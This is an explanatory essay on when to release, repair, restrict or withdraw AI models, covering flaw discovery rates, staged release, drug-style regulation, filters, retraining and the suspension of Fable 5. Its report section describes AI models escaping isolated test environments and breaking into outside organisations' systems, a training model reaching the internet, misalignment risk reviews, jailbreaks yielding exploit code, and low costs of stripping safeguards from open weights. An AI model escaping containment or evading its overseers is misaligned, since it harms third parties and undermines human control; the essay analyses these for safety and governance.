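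A new search method can raise the discovery rate of every flaw at once, as AI has begun to do for software. In the example with 41 hard flaws left after two years, people would normally find about four in the third year. If searching became ten times as effective, they would find 26. Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling assumes that each flaw's discovery rate stays the same, so it would rise too. For a product that started with 100 flaws, ten years of use and repair lower the ceiling to 3.7 new failures per year. A tenfold improvement in searching would raise it back to 37, its level after the first year.

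## What should discovery times change about releasing a model?

The harder a model will be to correct after release, the more its developer should do to find flaws beforehand. Extra testing finds fewer and fewer flaws, and some appear only when large numbers of people use the model, so any model will reach its users with latent flaws. The damage they do depends largely on how soon the developer can stop it, which can take a month or less for a hosted model and years for an open-weight one.

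A developer with a finished model can release it to everyone now, test it for longer, or release it in stages, giving more users access at each stage and checking the model between stages.

### Comparing the three choices

The expected loss from releasing a model depends on how many hidden flaws it has, how soon people find them, whether those people mean harm, how much damage each flaw does and how long that damage takes to stop. Delaying the release also causes a loss, because people go without the model's benefits.

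In this example with invented numbers, a model has 20 hidden flaws that all surface soon after full release. Each then does one unit of damage per month while everyone is using the model. If the model is hosted, the developer fixes each flaw after one month. If it is open-weight, the developer can't fix the copies, but people gradually switch to newer models, so use and monthly damage halve every 18 months. The total damage per flaw then equals 18/0.693, or about 26, months at the full rate.

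The three choices work out like this:

- Release now: people find all 20 flaws after release.
- Release in stages: a tenth of the users get the hosted model now, and the rest wait three months. The early users find 10 flaws, which the developer fixes before it opens the model to everyone or publishes the weights.
- Test longer: testers work for another three months and find 4 flaws.

Each month that all users have to wait counts as 5 units of damage. In the staged release of the hosted model, the 10 flaws found early do a tenth of the usual damage for a month, or 1 unit in total. The other 10 flaws do 10 units of damage after full release, and the wait adds 13.5 units, for a total of 24.5.

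| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | 520 |
| Release in stages | 24.5 | 274.5 |
| Test longer | 31 | 431 |

With these numbers, the developer should release the hosted model immediately and the open-weight model in stages. But the ranking is easy to reverse.

| Changed assumption | Best choice if hosted | Best choice if open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | Release now | Stages |
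| Waiting costs 1 unit per month | Stages | Stages |
| Waiting costs 100 units per month | Release now | Release now |
| Fixing a hosted flaw takes two months | Stages | Stages |
| Early users find only 1 flaw | Release now | Test longer |
| Extra testing finds 12 flaws | Release now | Test longer |

The number of flaws that early users find is especially uncertain. At the discovery rate for open-source software, 0.24 per year, they would find only about 6% of the flaws in three months, or one in this example. If most of a model's flaws are easy to find, as the first-day jailbreaks of GPT-5 suggest, they could find far more in that time.

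Slow discovery also widens the gap between the two kinds of model. Suppose flaws surface at the software rate instead of all at once, and the developer retires the hosted model after a year. Only 21% of its flaws will have surfaced by then, so the average flaw does about 0.2 units of damage. For the open-weight model, the average is:

26 × r / (r + s)

Here r is the discovery rate and s is the rate at which use declines, 0.46 per year. The formula comes from multiplying the chance of discovery at each moment by the use that still lies ahead, then adding up the results. It gives about 9 units per flaw, more than 40 times the figure for the hosted model, compared with 26 times when every flaw surfaces at once. (Retiring a model doesn't help if its successor has inherited the flaw.)

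Who finds a flaw also matters. If a researcher reports one privately, the developer of a hosted model may be able to fix it before it does damage. A private report helps much less once people have downloaded the weights, because publishing a corrected version can show attackers what is wrong with the old one.

The least realistic assumption is that damage builds up evenly from month to month. If a flaw helps someone make a biological weapon, correcting the model a month later won't undo the harm, so a hosted model loses most of its advantage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, partly for this reason. To reduce irreversible harms much, the developer has to find or block the flaw before a dangerous person gets access.

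### What does more testing buy?

In the pattern Brady and colleagues described for large systems, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the total time spent on testing and repair. Three more months of this work would therefore cut the rate by a third if a developer had already spent six months on it, but by only a ninth after two years.

A developer can also use the time to prepare for flaws it won't find. Suppose the developer of the hosted model spends three months on better monitoring and can then fix a flaw in a week instead of a month. The damage from the 20 flaws falls from 20 units to about 5, whereas finding four of them would lower it only to 16. Faster repair also limits the damage from kinds of flaw nobody thought to test for.

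OpenAI's delays in August 2026 were partly of this kind. During a security test in July, its models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest risk category for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes work on securing research environments, monitoring models' reasoning and improving alignment, or making models behave as their developers intend. The company also paused one type of training on its newest model for two weeks, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

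### When do stages help?

Even a small first stage can involve far more use than testing does. If a service has 100 million weekly users, a 1% stage reaches a million people. If each of them uses the model for ten minutes a week, that adds up to about 167,000 hours of weekly use, compared with the roughly 5,000 hours GPT-5's testers spent in total. A harm that affects one user in a million at random would probably affect someone in that first stage. Users also connect the model to inboxes, databases and other programs in combinations that no tester would think of.

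But most of those hours are ordinary use, which rarely reveals a flaw that somebody has to search for. The first users may also differ from later ones. When a developer starts with vetted companies, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, the group includes few attackers, just as rofecoxib's trials included few heart patients.

A staged release can also be too short to reveal a flaw. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in stages in 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November, but researchers didn't report until 2023 that it couldn't repeat certain strings.

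#### Somebody has to be watching

If nobody looks for flaws during the first stage, the developer fixes none of them. In the illustration, the staged release of the open-weight model would then cost at least 533.5 units, more than an immediate release.

Monitoring is hard even for a company that keeps complete records. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet by mistake, and found three in which it had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records, and that staff noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about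 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

#### Somebody has to be able to cut back access

A warning is useful only if the developer can act on it. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access through a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

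A company can likewise cut off a hosted model's users, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5. It can't do this once it has given the weights to even a small group, because one leaked copy would start the 26 months of exposure for everyone. Staged release of an open-weight model therefore works best if the developer hosts the model in all the early stages and publishes the weights last.

Some restricted stages of a release never need to end. 日本時事新聞 describes two programmes, Daybreak for defending computer systems and Rosalind for the life sciences, through which OpenAI gives only vetted specialists access to its models' strongest abilities in those fields. The specialists get the benefits without waiting for a model to become safe enough for everyone.

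### Should regulators approve AI models as they approve drugs?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued for oversight modelled on the FDA in *Safe before sale* (2023). Developers would have to show a regulator that a model was safe enough before selling it, and the regulator would keep checking afterwards. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, examined the FDA's history in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) and emphasised the agency's power to keep a product off the market. That power gives companies a strong reason to produce evidence they might otherwise never collect.

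The record on drugs supports part of this case. An approved drug can still have latent harms, but approval creates a public list of products and gives regulators a legal basis for requiring further studies. A similar register of AI models and their flaws would help researchers measure discovery times, even if the regulator never refused a release.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised several doubts in *An FDA for AI?* (2024):

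- It is hard to define the product. A drug is a fixed substance, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it isn't clear when it becomes a new product that needs fresh approval.
- Nobody knows the full range of possible harms, so a regulator can't simply choose one outcome and run a trial to measure it.
- Harm can spread to people who never used the model, whereas a drug mostly harms its patients.
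- Many organisations share responsibility for what a model does, including those that adapt it and those that build it into their own products.

They concluded that simply copying drug approval would work badly for AI, though better tests and experience with other rules could make some form of it workable.

Missing tests may be the most serious of these problems at present. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. A regulator deciding today would therefore mostly be choosing whose judgement to trust. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence before anyone tries to certify safety.

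#### The cost of delay

Economists have argued about slow drug approval for half a century. In 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works, not only that it is safe. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in other countries. Regulators may still be too cautious, because people harmed by a drug can be identified and blame the agency, while those who would have benefited from a delayed drug usually never know it.

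Delay matters even more for a product that may be obsolete within a year or two. In the illustration, a one-year review loses 60 units, three times the damage all 20 flaws would do in a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the same review would beat immediate release if it found just three flaws, but it would have to find 12 to beat staged release. Mandatory approval therefore makes most sense for publishing weights and where harms would be irreversible. For other hosted models, a regulator could allow the first stage and require evidence from it before allowing the next.

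OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. These measures could fall well short of drug-style approval, which a regulator can refuse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

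### Does open release put more eyes on the flaws?

Supporters of open release argue that more people can find a model's flaws if anyone can examine it. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, repeat each other's experiments and continue their work after a company loses interest. Users don't depend on one company's decision to keep a model available. Open weights have also helped expose flaws in closed models, as with the jailbreaking technique of Zou and colleagues.

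However, people may not look for flaws just because they can. Heartbleed and the EDK II flaw went unnoticed for years in public code. Finding a flaw also doesn't remove it from copies that people have already downloaded. If the discovery rate in the earlier formula doubles, the average damage per flaw rises from about 9 units to 13, because flaws surface while more people are still using the model. The extra scrutiny may help the next model more, because its developer can fix the flaws before release.

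A fair comparison counts only the damage the release adds. If attackers can already do the same damage with another model, withholding this one prevents little. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on security tasks, so this argument applies to many releases. It is weakest for a model that is much more capable than any already available.

A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, so it should test what others could modify the model to do as well as how it behaves at release. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as possible to see whether an attacker could raise their biological or cyber abilities to the level its framework calls High. It also asked outside experts to review the method. The test could still miss abilities that a better training technique would bring out years later.

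### What do companies do now?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to outside users. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before moving it to the next stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Employees then use the model for real work, and OpenAI tests it further before release, with outside testers for the most capable models. After release, people and AI agents look for signs of misuse across accounts.

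Releasing a model to staff first can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor.

But a small group of users doesn't guarantee a small risk. The versions OpenAI's staff use can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* says a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through outside use. The first stage may therefore be the most dangerous for that kind of flaw.

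#### What can a safety case rule out?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of ability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

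Safety cases could improve release decisions by making a developer state its assumptions, which someone outside the company then has to check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial that began in November, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess, published in October, was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't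 confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or censored the review but did neither. Even so, the finding matters for future releases, because an argument that a model is too weak to do great harm no longer holds for a stronger successor.

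Anthropic cites experience with its earlier models as part of its case that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. As with the five safe products in the previous section, that record gives limited assurance, especially if the next model is very different. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have more hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some misalignment may appear only in circumstances its tests don't cover.

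An earlier review illustrates how much developers rely on evidence from after release. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. From the company's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It accepted the conclusion because its own later tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field of research suggested that the model couldn't do this. That is reasonable evidence for keeping a model on sale, but the public record didn't exist yet when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6.

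Later evidence can also be less favourable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published that finding on 5 November, almost four months later.

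## Can a flaw in released weights be fixed?

The developer of a hosted model can usually block a reported flaw within days or weeks, mostly by adding protection outside the model's weights. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Protection built into open weights has improved, but removing the best-known kind from a small model probably cost about $200.

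### Why a model has no faulty line

Adding one check fixed Heartbleed for every message of the faulty kind. A model's flawed behaviour comes from billions of weights that also produce all its other answers. Developers therefore correct a model mainly by training it on examples, and they can't be sure what it will learn from them. It may learn to refuse only the requests in the examples, or it may also start refusing harmless requests that resemble them.

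OpenAI had trouble tracing even a harmless habit. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company eventually traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its uses of the word. While training the model for this personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given higher rewards to answers that mentioned creatures.

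OpenAI had given those rewards only with the personality switched on, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with it off. Examples containing goblins also ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5. A tendency to give slightly worse medical advice would be much harder to trace than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

Testing a repair is also harder than it looks. Suppose users report 50 prompts that get a harmful answer, and the developer trains the model to refuse all 50. A test on the same 50 prompts would suggest a perfect repair even if the model had learned to refuse only those prompts. A better test uses new wordings of the requests. If 300 new wordings all fail to get the harmful answer, the rule of three puts the success rate of similar wordings below about 1%, though a very different wording might still work. The developer also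 has to check that the model still answers harmless requests on the same subject.

### Repairs to a hosted model

#### Changed instructions

Developers usually place hidden instructions before the user's message. These are ordinary text, so developers can change them almost immediately. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblins, so it added an instruction against them to Codex, its programming tool. The habit is still in the weights, and OpenAI published a short command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the goblins back.

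Even one sentence of instructions can have side effects. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, telling the models to keep their answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. While investigating complaints about the tool, staff removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests. They found that the new instruction had lowered the score on one test by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

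A plain instruction also does little against a broad weakness. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) compared instructions such as "Generate safe responses" with a learned prefix. The prefix is 50 artificial tokens placed before every input and trained to make the model answer more like a safer one. On tests for offensive language and gender bias, the instructions barely helped, while the prefix brought small open-weight models close to the safer models they imitated.

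For one version of Llama 2, the prefix adds only 0.003% to the number of weights, so a company could send it to customers as a small file. But the method needs a safer model to imitate, so it can't repair a flaw that every available model shares.

#### Filters on inputs and outputs

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The US government restricted access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it on 12 June. Anthropic trained a new filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or answers. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Users got the model back on 1 July. The 99% figure covers only that technique, and the new filter blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

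A broad filter can stop attacks that nobody has reported yet, but it inconveniences more users. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice and retraining the filter. This reduced the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

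Filters have become more precise and now need less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a simple check examines the model's internal calculations during every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more computing power. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. It needed a fortieth of the computing power of one of the team's intermediate designs.

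Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none found a single jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The result is encouraging but not conclusive. Another of the team's designs also survived the bounty programme, which pays testers for successful attacks, but experts outside the programme broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

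Attackers who get past a filter may also get worse answers from the model. Two techniques of the kind that beat older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%.

Developers have to keep updating a filter. In the 2023 data from *JailbreaksOverTime*, a filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining on the filter's own judgements, with no new human labels, kept the miss rate at about 0.3%. This works while jailbreaks change gradually, but it can fail against a completely new technique. The people who wrote those jailbreaks weren't trying to beat this filter, so a filter under deliberate attack could become outdated faster.

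#### Further training

Further training changes the weights themselves, and it can require very little data if the model has already learned the right behaviour. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes experiments that first damaged models' safeguards by training the models on 500 harmful examples. In three tests, this raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 1.5–23.6% to about 99%. Training on a single safe example then reduced it to 0–16.4%, below the starting level in each test.

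These models had learned to refuse harmful requests before the researchers damaged them. A weakness present from the start can be harder to remove, as KataGo's blind spot was.

#### Editing the weights

A developer can try to find the weights responsible for a fact or behaviour and change only those, instead of training the whole model. *Patcher* (2026) argues that such editing suits single facts but is often too narrow to repair weak safeguards or a backdoor whose effects are spread through the model.

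*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that, under standard conditions, an edit restored refusals in four models whose safeguards had been damaged by harmful training. In Llama 3.1, however, the edit worked less well after ordinary changes to the training set-up, and it failed against an attack designed to defeat it. An automatic check missed most of the failed repairs in that model.

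It is also hard to verify that an edit has removed knowledge from a model. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, memorised books came back after further training, so a test run straight after an edit can overstate how complete the repair is.

#### Retraining

Retraining lets a developer remove the cause of a flaw, such as bad data or a badly chosen reward, but it is slow. *JailbreaksOverTime* notes that the safety training of models in use is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. In 2025 Arif and colleagues wrote that developers usually released major versions once or twice a year.

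Releases have since become more frequent. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in about six months. But a new version can fix a flaw only if the developer understands it before training starts. The goblins were still present in GPT-5.5 because OpenAI found their cause after training had started.

### What else does a new version change?

A new version can score higher on average and still get some answers wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call this a negative flip. Suppose the old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 760. The new version may have lost 40 of the old correct answers and gained 100 others, but the totals show only the net gain of 60.

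Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive open-weight models. Each newer model scored 4 to 20 percentage points higher on average than its predecessor, but on one set of programming problems, each failed at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved. One newer model also named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, while its predecessor had correctly named the blue whale.

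Updates to hosted models can also introduce errors in answers that used to be correct. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a document answers a search query. One update to Google's Gemini improved its overall accuracy, but the new version got 5.7% of the older version's correct judgements wrong. For a smaller update, the figure was 2.3%.

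Some of these losses may be lucky guesses that the new version didn't repeat. On multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu found that most flips were among answers the old model had been unsure about, though the pattern was weaker in mathematics and programming. The new versions were also general upgrades, which change far more than a narrow repair, so the percentages probably overstate the damage from a typical safety fix. But the Claude Code instruction suggests that even a small change can do noticeable damage.

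A developer could limit the damage by predicting which answers will get worse. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answer, but none worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear improvement, of 1.8 percentage points. After a safety repair, sending requests back to the old model would also re-expose users to the original flaw.

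### Does a retrained model need its own jailbreak tests?

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues published a study of how far jailbreak results carry over from one model to another. For each of 25 collections of training data, they took three small models that other researchers had pretrained separately. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from most of its text.) They made two versions of each model, using the same safety training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model.

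| What the two models share | Correlation between their weaknesses | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate pretraining | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The order of the safety training made little difference to which jailbreak prompts succeeded, but a second pretraining run on the same data changed the pattern almost as much as different data did. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prompts succeeded in the same pattern on both models. A jailbreak counted as reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten.

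If a developer repeated the pretraining on the same data, about two in five reliable jailbreaks would stop being reliable, and about as many others would become reliable. The developer would need a new search to find these, because they would not be on the old list. Old results are more useful when the developer keeps the pretrained model and repeats only the safety training. Even then, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same in only 67% of model pairs, compared with 27% after separate pretraining.

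Retraining a model the same way is also a poor fix. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model still worked 93% as often on a separately pretrained one. The largest models in the study had only a billion weights, so the difference may be larger or smaller between the most capable models.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The fastest repairs are filters and instructions, but these are outside the weights, so anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* contrasts open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers can block jailbreaks as people find them.

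A corrected version helps people who want the flaw fixed, though they may be slow to install it, as happened with Heartbleed. It doesn't stop anyone who wants to exploit the flaw, because they can keep the old copy.

Many people adapt open-weight models and publish the results. A company that trains a medical assistant from an open model starts with that model's weights and may keep the model's flaws. If the original developer publishes a corrected model, the company has to repeat its training on the new version and test the assistant again, much as each server maker had to build the EDK II fix into its own firmware.

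Chang and colleagues' results suggest that adapted models inherit many of the original model's weaknesses. They could always tell which of 75 pretrained models a version came from by looking at which jailbreaks worked on it. However, the versions they compared differed only in the order of their safety training. A medical assistant trained on new material could differ more from its original.

People with the weights can also remove the safeguards on purpose. In *Safety at One Shot*, 500 harmful examples were enough to make nearly every harmful request succeed. The *State of Jailbreaks* talk reported much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can change than in protecting closed ones.

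### Can developers build protection in before release?

Built-in protection is meant to make a dangerous ability hard to restore. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risks from open-weight models, compares methods by how many training steps they withstand. In each step, the attacker adjusts the weights slightly using a batch of examples.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects it for only a few steps of fine-tuning meant to undo that training. TAR, a method that trains a model to resist such tampering, protected a model with 8 billion weights for hundreds of steps. Removing dangerous material from the training data gave the biggest improvement. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models with 6.9 billion weights trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps. The paper's most resistant model also had two safeguards added after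 the main training.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data probably works better than refusal training because the model never learns that material. An attacker has to teach it to the model, whereas a model trained to refuse already has the knowledge.

Even so, the essay estimates that 10,000 steps cost only about $200. It cites estimates that, each year, computing hardware becomes about 1.4 times as cost-effective and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these would lower the cost by a factor of 4.2 each year. The table shows what this would mean if the cost of removing the protection rose in proportion to the model's size.

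| Number of weights | Cost now | Cost in three years, with cheaper hardware only | Cost in three years, with better methods too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $200 | $73 | $2.70 |
| 70 billion | $2,000 | $730 | $27 |
| 700 billion | $20,000 | $7,300 | $270 |

The table assumes that the cost rises in proportion to model size. According to the essay, no published measurements of this relationship were known. The cost could rise more slowly, because larger models can learn from fewer examples and may work out missing knowledge from related subjects. A better form of protection could make it rise faster.

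The cost of training a similar model from scratch also limits what any built-in protection can achieve, because an attacker won't pay more than that to remove it. Evo 2, a model that generates genetic sequences, cost about $10 million to train. If training costs fall at the faster rate, an equivalent model would cost about $135,000 after three years.

The protection still has some value despite these figures. The $200 buys the ability to pass tests that only approximate dangerous knowledge, and building a biological weapon also requires a laboratory and practical skill. But people who can pay for a laboratory are unlikely to be deterred by a few thousand dollars in computing costs. The essay therefore treats built-in protection mainly as a way to gain time for other defences.

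Data filtering requires a developer to know in advance which material is dangerous, so it can't protect against a kind of harm nobody has thought of. It also can't stop a user from finding the missing information elsewhere and adding it to a prompt.

### How dangerous is an outdated model?

An old copy of a model stays the same while attack methods improve. A jailbreak invented in 2028 may work on weights downloaded in 2025, and nobody can add a defence to that copy without its owner's help. Newer AI systems can also do more of the technical work of removing safeguards, so attackers will need less skill and money.

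The main reply is that, as with a new release, only the harm a model adds should count. Anthropic applies this idea in its proposed scale for jailbreak severity, which measures how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools. In the Amazon report, the jailbroken Fable 5 had written code to exploit one software flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do the same, including its smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but the comparison makes sense for old open-weight models too.

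Newer models offer more protection against cyberattacks, because defenders can use them to find and fix the flaws that an old model could exploit. They help less against biological weapons, because instructions for making a dangerous virus don't stop working when a better model comes out, and vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches.

The risk added by an old model has to be measured against the other models attackers can use. If the newest hosted models have strong filters, an unprotected model from three years ago could still be the best one attackers can get. If newer open-weight models are more capable and their safeguards are just as easy to remove, the old model adds little risk, but only because the newer ones are more dangerous.

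None of this helps people who still rely on an old model for legitimate work. If a clinic uses a model that misreads certain test results, its patients are at risk however good newer models are. An outdated assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email can still expose its owner's inbox. These users are in much the same position as the owner of an unpatched server, and they may not know that a safer version exists.

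## When should a model be withdrawn or retired?

A developer should withdraw a model in an emergency if leaving it available would add more harm than losing it would cause its users. Age alone is a poor reason to retire a model. An old model can be safer than its replacement, though usually only if its developer still repairs it.

An emergency withdrawal cuts off access within hours or days because of a newly found danger. A planned retirement ends access on a date announced in advance, usually because a newer model has replaced the old one. At the end of support, the model stays available but its developer stops updating it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* calls models at that stage "legacy". No model had that label in early December 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview was close to it, because Anthropic had stopped recommending it in June and hadn't set a date for switching it off.

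The first two options exist only for hosted models, since nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 was available only to a few trusted partners, who could use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were to be expected.

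By Thursday, Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials that evening, and that at least five other companies had called by the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so. A formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

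The order was an export control that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US had never before used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use.

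#### The government's reasons

The order gave Anthropic few details. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Press reports also said officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion.

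David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person close to Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. The accounts differ mainly on how much the government told the company.

Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every company, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

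#### Was the suspension justified?

Later tests support Anthropic's view of this jailbreak. When Anthropic tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, those models found the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

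But the comparison with weaker models doesn't fully address the government's concern. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and a hole found within two days was some evidence that there were others. On that Friday, nobody could be sure how widely the technique would work. Suspending the model for a few days to find out would have been defensible.

Cutting off every user for almost three weeks is harder to defend. A British member of parliament said hospitals had been using Fable 5, and the order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders using it to find flaws. A narrower remedy would have been to send all requests about software security to Opus 4.8, which already handles requests that Fable 5's filters block. Such a broad filter would have disrupted a lot of ordinary programming, but most other users would have kept a working model.

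Export law is also an awkward way to withdraw a model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of a hosted model never leave the country, so it is unclear whether using one from abroad counts as an export. Open-weight models have not so far faced such restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. The government therefore used its strongest measure on a hosted model, the kind that is easiest to correct.

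#### How access returned

On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new filter described in the previous section.

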